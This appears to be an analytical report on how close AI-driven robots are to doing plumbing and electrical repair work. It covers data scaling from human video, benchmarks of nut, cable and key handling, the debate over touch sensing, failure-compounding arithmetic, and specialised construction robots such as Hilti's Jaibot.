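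The robots were also slow. In one of Figure's videos, a robot took more than five minutes on four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The homes may also have been easier than most. The reporter at 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Plumbing repairs can involve darker, tighter spaces, such as the one behind a boiler.

### Learning from recordings of people

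The biggest difference in Figure's table is between the results for two models that had the same design, training data for the chores and tests. One model began with random parameters, while the other had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks.

A recording of a person doesn't contain robot commands, so engineers need a substitute. In a common method, the person wears a camera on their head, and software finds the hands in each frame and estimates their path in three dimensions. Engineers treat that path as the path of a robot's grippers. The recording then has the same parts as a robot recording: pictures, an instruction and a series of movements. The model learns to predict the movements, and a smaller amount of robot data teaches it how to produce them with motors. Humanoid robots suit this method because their cameras and hands are roughly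 where a person's eyes and hands are.

In a separate experiment, Physical Intelligence compared how its models represented human and robot recordings internally. Models with little or no pretraining on robot data represented the two very differently, so they had little chance of applying what they learned from one to the other. As the company added robot data from other tasks, the representations aligned, even though the human recordings stayed the same. Human video may therefore be most useful to companies that already have a lot of robot data.

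Some researchers avoid part of the problem by having people demonstrate tasks with a device that stands in for the robot's gripper, so human finger movements don't have to be translated into gripper movements. For *RDT2*, a model meant to control different robot arms, researchers collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a portable hand-held device of this kind.

Figure collects recordings on a much larger scale. Its 2025 announcement, *Project Go-Big*, describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help build its dataset. Figure also pays members of the public for videos through its Index app. *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploaded videos and 44,000 weekly users. The company had paid them $15 million, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Bet*, or less than a dollar per video. By September, Index was receiving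 about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That comes to roughly 50,000 hours a day, or an average of a little over an hour a day per weekly user.

Figure stresses that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so the model was not trained mainly on any one of them. But the dataset is so large that even a small share can contain a lot of practice. At the September rate, 1.9% of one day's recordings would be about 950 hours, enough for a person to become quite good at folding towels.

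The table also compares Index with a weak baseline, a model that starts from random parameters and so has no general knowledge. π0.7 and Helix 02 each started from a model already trained on pictures and text. The rise from 8% to 56% shows that Index is a far better starting point than random parameters, but not how much better it is than the usual one.

Figure also reported a scaling relation, a regular link between the amount of data and the result. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, with everything else the same. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movements. From the first three models, Figure predicted the error of the fourth and missed by 0.54% of the whole range. Others have found similar patterns. Generalist, a rival start-up, reported in 2025 that its GEN-0 model improved predictably with more data, a larger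 size and more computing. Nvidia increased the human video in its EgoScale project from 1,000 to 20,000 hours and saw steady gains, including on five tasks that need nimble hands, such as rolling up a shirt.

The relation appeals to Figure because it can estimate the benefit of more data before paying for it. The company has committed $3.5 billion to computing, starting in the second half of 2027. But the relation concerns prediction error, and reducing that error may not lead to more finished chores, which are what customers care about. Most of a recording shows hands moving through air or holding something steadily, and a model can reduce its average error by improving on those parts. Chores tend to fail in the brief moments when a finger catches the wrong layer of cloth. Figure has published success rates for a model with no Index data and for one with all of it, but none for the amounts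 in between. It is also much easier to predict the effect of doubling the data once than of doubling it ten times.

People filming their chores will not produce many recordings of corroded valves. In October 2026, a company called HUMXN sought repair data more directly by offering free plumbing and electrical repairs in exchange for recordings. Repair robots lack this kind of data, which comes from real faults in houses and includes the time a plumber spends working out which joint is leaking.

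Recording plumbers at work might not be very expensive. Suppose an hour of a plumber's time costs $150, which is an invented price. Ten thousand hours of recordings, about as much as the RDT2 researchers collected, would cost $1.5 million. A million hours would cost $150 million and keep about 550 plumbers busy for a year. A well-funded company could afford that, since Figure plans to spend $1 billion on data and computing in a year.

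The quality of the recordings is a harder problem. Like the repair videos already on the internet, they would probably not show how much force the plumber used. Good plumbers make few mistakes, so the recordings would also contain few examples of recovering from one, which a robot would need more often than a plumber does. And a leak may appear a week after filming, so somebody would have to go back and check the work to label it properly.

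### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots will soon advance the way chatbots have. In 2025 he described a "100,000-year data gap" because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable data. To close the gap, he recommends that companies use conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell for particular jobs, then collect data while the robots do those jobs.

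Other estimates differ but are all large. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and gets about 100 million hours, or 20,000 years. The largest robot dataset in that comparison had 40,000 hours.

Index takes in more than 40,000 hours of human video every day. At that rate it would reach Sawtell-Rickson's 100 million hours in about five and a half years and Goldberg's total, which is five times as large, in about 27. It would take less time if the daily intake keeps growing. If an hour of human video is a fair substitute for an hour of reading, the gap should close within a few decades at most, and perhaps within one.

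The weak point is the exchange rate between text and robot data, which could be wrong in either direction. A language model trains on text and produces text, but a robot trained on video of people has to produce movements, and the video leaves out force. An hour of video may therefore be worth only a few minutes of robot data. On the other hand, a robot doesn't need data on the scale of the whole internet to fold towels. Helix 2.5 and π0.7 do useful things with far less than 100,000 years of experience, and π0.7 learned new kitchen tasks from a few rounds of spoken coaching. The gap is based on how much data language models used, and nobody has shown that robots need the same amount.

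Goldberg's argument would be stronger if success rates levelled off as companies added human data, but nothing published so far shows that. The companies need to show that success rates keep rising with data, both for laundry and for work where force matters. Figure could settle part of this with little extra effort by running the same 420 trials with its four models of different sizes.

Goldberg's remedy also fits the trades. A machine that does one building task well enough to sell would work at hundreds of real sites and record data there, which could later help train a general-purpose robot. Conventional engineering can therefore complement large models, and a company that started with such a machine might automate plumbing sooner than one that started with towel folding.

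### From tidying to repair

For robot plumbing, the most encouraging part of the Helix 2.5 result is how the robots moved between grasps. They found their way around unfamiliar rooms, stepped back when they were badly placed, and walked to the other side of a bed to reach a corner. They succeeded at least once in every home. It now looks as though robots can do at least simple chores without a separate round of training for each new house. A few years ago it was reasonable to think they would need one, which would have ruled out repair calls altogether.

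The success rate is less encouraging, because a repair also has many steps. If each toy is an independent step, a robot that clears about 14 toys in 40% of trials gets each toy right about 94% of the time. By the same reasoning, Figure's robots got each towel right about 89% of the time. The 16-step socket job would succeed 35% of the time at 94% per step, and 15% of the time at 89%. The comparison is rough, since one toy under a sofa can spoil a whole trial. But it probably overstates the robot's chances, because putting a toy in a basket is easier than feeding a cable through a wall.

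To reach the 99.94% success rate per step needed to finish 99 sockets in 100, the robot would have to cut its failure rate about a hundredfold from the toy level. How long that takes depends on how much each doubling of training data reduces failures, which nobody has measured. If each doubling halved them, seven doublings would be enough, and a company could manage that. If each doubling cut them by only a fifth, it would take about 21 doublings, or two million times as much data, and companies would need a different method. Both rates are made up for illustration, and both are consistent with everything Figure has published.

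Mistakes also do more damage in repair work than in tidying. A robot can refold a towel, but if it cuts into a copper pipe, the pipe needs repair too. The robots in these tests could also check their results by sight, whereas a pipe joint can look perfect and still leak. A robot's success rate at tidying is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do repairs, even if it has trained on plumbing. Laboratory tests with keys, cables and tools are better guides to the hand skills involved.

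A supervised robot could have a success rate far below 99.94% and still be useful, because a plumber standing by could rescue some of the failed jobs, but it would have to save the plumber time. A robot that fails four jobs in ten and takes over a minute to fold a towel would save little time, since the plumber would have to watch it.

The wide range of plumbing jobs is a separate problem. Figure trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each of three chores. A plumber does far more than three kinds of job, some only a few times a year, and collecting a new dataset for each would take a company too much money or time. Physical Intelligence's coaching is more promising here because a person can explain an unusual job in a few minutes. But its robots only had to recombine movements they could already make. Telling a robot to screw on a nut won't help if it has never learned to find the thread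 by feel.

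## Tests of the hand skills that repair work needs

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a robot completes a plumbing or wiring repair from start to finish. Researchers have tested separate skills, such as threading a nut, plugging in a cable or turning a key. These tests leave out diagnosis and most of the difficulty of reaching the parts, but they cover controlling force, sensing touch and using tools, which hardly matter when a robot is picking up toys.

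### Epoch AI's ratings

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reviewed what autonomous robots could do. It rated each task on a five-step scale, considering the reliability, speed and cost of the best robot of any shape, and whether the robot's skill carried over to new objects and places.

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings.
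2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have most of the abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings, so a company could consider using them.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real in a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, well enough to pay their way.

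Three of the tasks resemble repair work. Epoch put assembling IKEA furniture on the first step, and connecting cables inside a PC case and inserting small objects such as keys on the second. It put folding basic laundry on the third step and picking mixed goods in a warehouse on the fifth.

Under these definitions, the furniture must be a model the robot has not trained on, the robot may take at most four times as long as an average person, and the result must be sturdy enough for normal use. Keys must also be new to the robot. These strict requirements suit the trades, since plumbers can rarely practise on a customer's valve before working on it.

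Epoch found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but it doesn't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Speed matters more for repairs, where the household may have no water until the robot finishes.

### Cables and connectors

To pass Epoch's PC test, a robot has to connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop case, and the computer then has to start. No robot had tried it. One system that Epoch cites plugged in four kinds of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI. It succeeded every time and took 27 seconds per connector. The Chinese battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. CATL's result is more impressive because those connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. But in both cases the robot could reach the socket easily, and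 a battery factory can present every pack in the same position.

A robot can score high on this kind of task without completing it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on a model that controls robots, gave 0.9 points out of 1 to a robot that pushed a power plug partway into its socket, and 0.6 to one that tried and failed. An electrician would accept neither result, and a partly inserted plug can overheat.

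Threading a cable through an opening is closer to Allen Gallant's job of adding a socket. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) reports that visual prompts raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on this task from 47% to 77%. The test was run in a simulator where the robot could see both the cable and the opening, whereas Gallant had to fish his cable up through a wall.

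Factory machines commonly cut wires, strip them and crimp metal terminals onto the ends, according to *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026). Pushing the terminals into a plastic housing is harder, and researchers are still working on automating it. The stripping and crimping machines take wire from a reel, with its end in a known position, while an electrician has to work with a few inches of stiff wire sticking out of a box, perhaps with old paint on it.

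The study closest to wiring a panel is *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026), in which a robot learns to fit terminal blocks onto the metal rail inside an electrical cabinet. The robot lowers the block until it senses contact, then slides it along with constant pressure until a hook on the block meets the edge of the rail. A person would do much the same by feel. However, the robot starts with the block already in its gripper and doesn't connect any wires to it.

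Epoch's rating for cables still looks right. Robots can plug things in when the socket is in the open, but none of these results comes from a cramped space where someone else has already run the cables.

### Nuts, screws and keys

The most useful test of these skills is *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave a robot arm with a two-jawed gripper and a wrist camera six everyday tasks, including threading a nut, tightening a screw with an Allen key and plugging in a charger. For each task, a person made 100 demonstrations with a hand-held version of the gripper, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model on them. They then ran 30 trials per task, each limited to one minute.

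The tests covered π0.5, an older, camera-only model related to π0.7, and FTP-1, which builds on π0.5 and adds touch sensors in the fingertips.

| Task | π0.5, cameras only | FTP-1, with touch | Time a person took | Trials with force above 40 newtons (π0.5 / FTP-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17.5 seconds | 27% / 83% |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 17 of 30 (57%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 19.7 seconds | 7% / 3% |
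| Plug in a charger | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 7.3 seconds | 40% / 40% |
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 30 of 30 (100%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 7.6 seconds | 7% / 43% |

When π0.5 succeeded, it was not slow. It took 1.2 times as long as the person on the nut and 1.5 times as long on the screw, and was slightly faster on the charger. (The person was using the hand-held gripper and could see only the view from its camera, so a plumber with bare hands would be quicker.)

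The robot mainly had trouble lining things up. A doorknob guides the hand because it can only turn one way, but a nut or a plug has to be in the right place before it will move at all. The last column of the table shows what can happen when a part is out of place. Forty newtons is roughly the weight of a four-kilogram bag. Xiang and colleagues measured two real sockets and found that plugging into them took between 5 and 37 newtons, so a robot pressing harder than that was probably pushing the plug against the face of the socket.

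These were also easy versions of the tasks. The parts were clean printed plastic, held to a board with Velcro, and the robot succeeded with the nut once the threads had engaged, even if the nut was not snug.

Taking a nut off is harder still for a two-jaw gripper. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by letting it control a pair of arms directly. The model got no demonstrations of the tasks and no force measurements. It lined up a charger with a socket in all three trials, though it didn't have to plug the charger in. It failed all three trials at unscrewing a bottle cap and all three at unscrewing a nut.

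The gripper could turn the cap only part of the way before the arm reached its limit. It then had to let go, rotate back, grip again and continue without undoing its progress. For the nut, the other arm also had to hold the bolt still. Astra failed every task that needed this repeated gripping, in 12 real and 12 simulated trials. Plumbers do this constantly, since the compression nut on a shut-off valve takes several turns. Yu and colleagues note that a gripper that could turn continuously would make the task easier. Hardware designers might solve this problem before AI companies do, at least for fittings with enough room around them.

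To use a key, a robot has to line it up with the lock and then turn it. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. In one of the hardest, somebody drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's palm, and the robot has to get the right key into a lock and turn it without putting the keys down.

Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed a robot opening a lock with a key. The robot picked the key up from a table, which is easier than Holson's version, but it had to turn the key around between its grippers. The company attempted most of the other challenges, and its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. A model without the company's earlier training on robot data completed none of the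 tasks.

Epoch estimates that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. It also noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. This suggests that the robot had learned those particular locks, so key use stayed on the second step.

Robots can reliably drive screws when the screw is always in the same place. Le Fil Robotique's *Le MIRO U à six bras de Midea a fixé les vis* (2026) reports that a six-armed robot from Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, screwed the back panels onto 100,000 washing machines in a little over three months, or about 1,100 a day. Robots do much worse on varied furniture. In *A3D* (2026), two arms completed a screwing task in 11 of 15 trials. They failed most often because the planning software couldn't find a path for the arm, and there would be fewer paths inside a kitchen cupboard.

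The best reliability figures come from Generalist, whose GEN-1 model came out in April 2026. Its success rate averaged 99% on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining, according to The Robot Report. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) suggests in its title that one task was a kind of repair, which would be the closest any robot has come to repair work at that level of reliability.

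With an hour of data, a robot can learn a task in conditions like those in the data, but a plumber's conditions change with every house. If an hour per task were enough for plumbing, a company could cover 500 tasks with 500 hours of data, or about three months' work for one operator, and the variety of the work would be much less of an obstacle.

Robots still learn poorly from small amounts of data. In *Evo-DexBench*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models to control simulated five-fingered hands on groups of five similar tasks, such as turning various taps and knobs. Each model learned the tasks in a group together, from 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks and eight of the fifth. On the tasks with eight demonstrations, no model averaged more than a 15% success rate. On assembly tasks, which included inserting a plug, the best success rate was about 5% even with 50 demonstrations.

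### Furniture

Epoch put furniture on its lowest step because the best robot it found, at Berkeley, only held planks in position while a person drove the screws. (A robot in Singapore had built an IKEA chair years earlier, as Bach (2018), in *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task*, reported, but its programmers had told it how the pieces fit together.)

Newer work has made Epoch's description out of date. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assemble full-size IKEA furniture with two robot arms. In simulation, it completed a side table in 98% of trials, a shelf in 85% and a chair in 56%, and the assemblies took about 1 to 2.5 minutes. With real arms, it completed the chair in 40% of trials.

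The researchers made the job easier by starting every part within three centimetres of its expected position and by using magnets instead of screws, because they consider screwing a separate and harder problem. The robot had also trained on the same furniture, and a copy of π0.5 without that training never finished anything.

*Fabrica*, a system from MIT, works out the order of assembly, the grasps and the movements from the shapes of the parts, without demonstrations. It also designs fixtures to hold the parts, which helps in a workshop but not with a pipe that is already in a wall.

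Robots still can't do Epoch's task, which requires unfamiliar furniture, but they have done much more than fragments of it. The second step now seems a fairer rating than the first.

### Whether cameras are enough

A robot's own hand often hides the thing it is working on. Even on an open bench, a nut covers the tip of the screw beneath it and the body of a charger covers its pins. A robot repairing a valve can't count on having a camera behind the valve to show what is hidden. When Ma and colleagues removed the camera behind the furniture in their simulation, success on the side table fell from 98% to 45%.

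Cameras miss some information. *TacForcing* (2026) points out that images don't reliably show changes in force or the start of a slip. According to *ContactDP* (2026), the most useful signals in tight connectors often arise only at the moment of contact.

Rodney Brooks made the general version of this argument in September 2025, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He was responding to plans by Tesla and Figure to train humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands.

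Advocates of that plan point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where training on a lot of data produced spectacular results. Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique that came from decades of work on telephones. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together, and language models break text into meaningful pieces. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, because people have never had a good way to record, store or replay it.

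Brooks argues that touch is central to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment by the researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long and failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table. Brooks concludes that video leaves out too much for a robot to learn dexterity from it.

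The main reply is that robots have since done some of these things without any sense of touch. Holson, whom Brooks quoted at length, had shared many of Brooks's doubts and expected the key and peanut-butter challenges to require force sensors. He then visited Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots had none, as he told Scientific American for *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model can estimate the force from that.

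This also weakens Brooks's point about recording touch. A camera pointed at a soft finger records force as images, which engineers already know how to process. In the touch sensors that Xiang and colleagues used, a camera inside the fingertip similarly records how a gel pad changes shape.

The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. The woman did light the match, and taking four times as long as a person would be normal for a robot. But she could still feel forces in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

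However, Brooks had already given a good answer to the demonstration with the key when he warned that we can learn little about other tasks from videos of robot hands doing one task. Physical Intelligence has not shown that its robot can open a lock it hasn't trained on. The robot also succeeded only 52% of the time, so touch could still improve its results a lot.

Experiments that add touch have had mixed results. In *A2I-VLA* (2026), a model with force and touch sensors put a ring on a shaft in all 20 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 85%. In *TacZero* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model put a peg in a hole in 15 of 20 trials with touch readings and 10 of 20 without them. With so few trials, chance alone would produce gaps that large about one time in five. *A2I-VLA* reports a bigger improvement on a network connector, which is a harder task. But in the tests by Xiang and colleagues,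 touch didn't help overall and made performance on the Allen key task much worse.

Xiang and colleagues did find one advantage of touch that matters a lot for repairs. When they changed the tasks in ways a camera can't easily detect, such as how far a part had to turn or how hard it was to move, the camera-only models performed badly and the models with touch adapted better. Such differences are common in old plumbing, where a seized valve can look just like one that turns freely.

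Brooks therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about what robots can do with cameras on familiar objects, but his argument is still strong for old fittings. Touch sensors alone won't be enough, because models also have to learn how to use them.

### The hand itself

Most of the real robots in these tests have a gripper with two jaws that move together and apart, a design from the mid-1960s. It is simple and tough, but it can't easily shift a tool in its grip. It is also wide. Physical Intelligence had to skip one of Holson's shirt challenges because its gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve, and the space behind a tap is often tighter than a sleeve.

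A hand with jointed fingers could do more, but Brooks writes that nobody has made one with enough strength, toughness and working life for real industrial use. The main difficulty is space. Each joint needs an actuator, usually an electric motor, and a motor small enough to fit in a finger spins fast with little force. Gears slow it down and multiply the force, but their tiny teeth take the shock when a finger knocks against a cupboard. Friction in the gears also makes it harder to estimate from the motor's current how hard the finger is pressing.

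Some designers put the motors in the forearm instead and pull the fingers with thin cables that work much like the tendons in a human arm. The motors can then be bigger and the fingers slimmer. But the cables rub and eventually fray. They also stretch, and then the finger no longer goes exactly where the software sends it.

Tesla's experience suggests that money doesn't quickly solve the problem of building a robot hand. According to 易, by the company's call in October 2026 it had largely settled the design of most of Optimus's mechanical and electrical systems, but not the hand, which had custom gears and doubtful long-term reliability. A good demonstration can last only a minute, so it doesn't show whether a hand will survive the thousands of hours of work required of it.

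Touch sensors wear out, so Xiang and colleagues covered theirs with a layer of gripper material to protect the gel. They removed the sensors for two tasks, picking up a thin card and taking a utensil out of a full bin, partly because the sensors were too bulky. The sensors felt only what touched the fingertip, whereas a person holding the same gripper could feel a bump anywhere along it.

Strength is probably a smaller problem, because a long wrench multiplies force for a robot just as it does for a plumber. The robot's fingers still have to keep the wrench from slipping off the nut. A robot could also carry a power tool that stops at a set torque, so it wouldn't need to feel when a nut is snug.

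No robot in these tests worked on a wet, corroded or gritty fitting, though Physical Intelligence's robots did wash a greasy pan. Grit scratches soft fingertips, and water gets into motors and electronics. A waterproof glove would keep both out, but it would put another layer between the sensors and the fitting.

### From one step to a whole job

Gallant's socket job has 16 written steps, but most involve several movements, so a robot might have about 40 movements to get right. If each movement succeeds 99% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it will finish 67% of jobs. At 99.9% per movement, it will finish 96%.

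Ma and colleagues recorded this effect on their real chair. The share of trials still going after each of the seven stages was 80%, 73%, 60%, 53%, 47%, 47% and 40%. The chair takes about 25 skills, so the robot got each one right about 96% of the time. At that rate, it would finish a 40-step job 23% of the time.

Retrying changes the picture enormously. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot may make up to *k* attempts at each of *n* steps. If it always notices a failure, and a failure does no harm, its chance of finishing the job is

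$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^{k}\right]^{n}$$

For 40 steps, this gives:

| Success per attempt | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 95% | 13% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A robot that gets each step right only 90% of the time would be very unreliable without retries, but quite reliable if it could retry each step twice. Robots can already retry some failed steps. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's grip, the robot could put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to adjust its hold, or use its other hand. Even π0.5's 47% success rate at threading a nut might be good enough, since 11 independent attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and a successful attempt takes only about 20 seconds.

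The formula relies on two generous assumptions, and neither holds in repair work. The first is that the robot notices every failure. A robot with a 90% success rate and one retry per step would finish about 67% of jobs correctly if it noticed every failure, but only about 10% if it noticed half of them. For example, a socket with live and neutral swapped will still light a lamp, so the robot would have no reason to try again. It can find and fix the mistake if it runs the electrical tests before anyone uses the socket. Otherwise, the fault could go unnoticed until someone gets an electric shock.

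The second assumption is that failures do no harm. A nut that goes on crooked can ruin its threads, and the robots in the nut test often used too much force. Retrying can't fix ruined threads or a cracked pipe. If 90% of attempts at each step succeeded, 9% failed harmlessly and 1% did permanent damage, a robot with unlimited retries would still damage something in 36% of 40-step jobs.

A company would therefore gain more from making the dangerous steps safer than from raising the average success rate. It could have the robot scan a wall twice before drilling, or use push-fit valves so that it never has to saw near a copper pipe. It could also leave those steps to a person. If a plumber did the four riskiest of the 40 steps, and mistakes on the other 36 were harmless and easy to notice, a robot that succeeded at each step 90% of the time and could retry it twice would finish its share of the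 job about 96% of the time. The plumber would still have to be in the house or able to control the robot's arms remotely.

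## Specialised machines that already do parts of the trades

Some robots already do commercial work in or near the trades, and few of them are humanoid. Each does one step of a job, usually one that is repetitive, dangerous or out of a person's reach, and workers do the rest.

### Pipes, power lines and railways

Robots have worked inside pipes for decades. To inspect a sewer that is too narrow to enter, a crew lowers a small crawler with lights and a camera into it, and an operator in a van steers the crawler and notes any cracks. If the pipe is damaged, the crew can often reline it without digging it up. They put a resin-soaked sleeve inside the old pipe, press it against the walls and harden it with steam, hot water or ultraviolet light. The sleeve also covers the openings where house drains join the sewer, so the operator sends in another robot with a cutter to reopen them.

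Gas companies in the United States and Britain have used a similar machine on old cast-iron mains. These mains have a joint every few metres, and the joints leak when their packing dries out. Crews ordinarily dig down to each joint to repair it. CISBOT, a robot from the New York firm ULC Technologies, enters the main through a single excavation while the gas is still flowing, drills into the joints from the inside and injects sealant. The crew steers it by camera. Most of the saving comes from not digging up the road. The machine has a limited future, though, because gas companies are replacing cast iron with plastic.

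Robots are attractive for power-line work mainly because they reduce the risk of a worker being electrocuted. State Grid, China's largest electricity company, uses two-armed robots on bucket trucks to connect cables to overhead lines without cutting the power. The robot scans the wires, a worker on the ground confirms where the connection should go, and the arms strip the insulation and fit a clamp. This probably comes closer to an electrician's work than anything else robots regularly do. But the wires are outdoors, in plain view and of a few standard types, and a crew still has to park the truck and watch the robot.

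In 2024, West Japan Railway started using a robot with a humanoid head and arms, mounted on the end of a crane on a truck that runs on rails. The operator sits in the cab, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with hand controls. Its first jobs were painting the steel supports for the overhead wires and cutting back trees, which did not involve work on the wires themselves.

All these machines need a crew, but they are still worth using because they avoid major expense or harm, such as digging a trench in a busy road or a worker's death. Few jobs inside a house offer such a large benefit.

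### Drilling holes in ceilings

In large buildings, pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from metal rods, and each rod needs a hole in the concrete above it. Workers drilling by hand hold a hammer drill overhead, in noise and dust, sometimes thousands of times. Konrad Fagertun, a co-founder of nLink, which made an early drilling robot, told Robohub that ceiling drilling was a small niche, but heavy and time-consuming work.

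The toolmaker Hilti launched its drilling robot, the Jaibot, in October 2020, according to liechtenstein.li's *Hilti construction robot for demanding tasks* (2020). It is an arm with a drill on a tracked base, and it works from a building information model (BIM), a digital plan that gives the position of every hole. A worker first sets up a total station, a tripod-mounted surveying instrument that locates the robot in the building, then drives the robot from area to area by remote control. In each area, the arm drills every hole it can reach, a vacuum removes the dust, and the robot marks each hole by trade. Hilti says it can run for up to eight hours on a charge. People still put in the anchors, hang the rods and install the pipes.

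The Jaibot can be much faster than people. A three-storey healthcare centre in Phoenix needed 10,000 holes. The mechanical, electrical and plumbing crews were estimated to be able to drill 300 a day between them, and one robot with one operator 500, which would cut the drilling from 33 working days to 20.

*Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025) describes a real job in Austin, where one operator and a Jaibot marked out and drilled 355 of the 378 holes on one level in 12 working hours. That is about 30 an hour, roughly half the Phoenix rate. The contractor still gained about two weeks, far more than the drilling itself could have taken, because the robot doesn't need markings on the floor and the crew could drill the ceiling before the floor was poured. Clark adds that the robot can't reach ceilings above 16.5 feet, and that the trades have to agree on where everything goes earlier than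 usual.

This probably replaces only a small share of an installer's work. If each of the three Phoenix crews had two people, drilling 10,000 holes by hand would take about 1,600 hours of labour. The building has about 150,000 square feet of floor. If the installers spend half an hour per square foot on all their work there, which is a guess, they work 75,000 hours in total, and drilling is about 2% of that. The share would still be small if the guess were well off, since drilling would reach 10% only if the crews installed all the pipes, ducts and wiring at about six minutes per square foot.

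Contractors can rent the Jaibot, and whether that saves money depends more on the number of holes than on the price. Projul, a construction-software company, quotes rents starting at $5,000 a month for a robot that marks floor plans. If the Jaibot rents for the same amount and labour is $55 an hour, then at the Phoenix speeds it saves about $8 a hole and covers its rent after about 630 holes in a month. The Phoenix building has far more holes than that. The Austin job had too few for labour savings alone to justify a month's rent, and a plumber who needs four holes to hang a boiler would have no reason to rent one.

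A simpler method can also reduce the need for a robot. The Phoenix contractor often casts metal inserts into the concrete when it pours the ceiling, so it only has to drill holes to correct mistakes. That would have left the robot about 5% of the holes, or one day's work.

Other companies also have drilling robots. Global Construction Review reports that two BauBot robots drilled 4,800 holes for a suspended ceiling in Utrecht. According to Concrete Connect, BauBots replaced a five-person crew and drilled nearly 9,000 holes, up to 24 centimetres deep, in a motorway tunnel in southern Germany. The lift maker Schindler has tried a robot that drills anchor holes in lift shafts, according to ABB's *Autonomous drilling robot debut*.

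Since its launch, the Jaibot has gained the ability to drill into concrete walls and corrugated metal ceilings, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Drill on corrugated metal deck ceilings and concrete walls*. The obvious next step is for a robot to insert the anchors too. Hitachi has developed a machine-learning method for finding holes whose edges are hard to make out, and reports that it is faster and succeeds more often than the usual spiral search. So pushing a bolt into a freshly drilled hole, which a worker does without thinking, was still a research problem years after the drilling robot went on sale.

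Adoption has been slow. Nearly five years after the launch, the Austin contractor still called its use of the Jaibot a pilot. However, the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation says in idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) that construction robots are increasingly moving from pilot projects into practice.

### Layout, bricks and drywall

Before anyone builds a wall or runs a pipe, somebody has to mark its position on the floor. Layout robots, such as those from Dusty Robotics, drive around and print the plan at full size. Projul, which sells software to builders, says that leasing one quickly pays for itself on projects of more than 50,000 square feet. It also says that a contractor on a Californian hospital estimated savings of over $200,000 from avoided mistakes. This is only one contractor's estimate, but errors plausibly cost more than the marking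 itself, since a misplaced line can put a whole run of pipe in the wrong place.

People still lay almost all bricks, although the work looks ideal for a robot because a long wall needs the same movement thousands of times. SAM, a machine from the American company Construction Robotics, picks up bricks, applies mortar and places them. According to Projul, a mason works beside it, doing the corners and window openings and checking the quality. BCG's *Getting Ready for Robotics in Property Development and Building* reported years ago that another machine, Hadrian X, could lay bricks eight times as fast as a person, so speed on a plain wall was evidently not the main obstacle to wider use of these machines.

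Robots do several separate steps of drywall work. Walls & Ceilings, a trade magazine, describes machines that hold a sheet against the ceiling while workers fasten it, and others that sand large surfaces. The Canvas robot sprays on the filler that hides the joints and then sands it, using force sensors to keep the pressure even. An operator has to attend to it about 30% of the time it runs. Canvas has sent five to seven drywall workers with its robots, while the ordinary method needs about five. The crew is no smaller, so any saving has to come from finishing sooner.

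### How many of these robots companies sell

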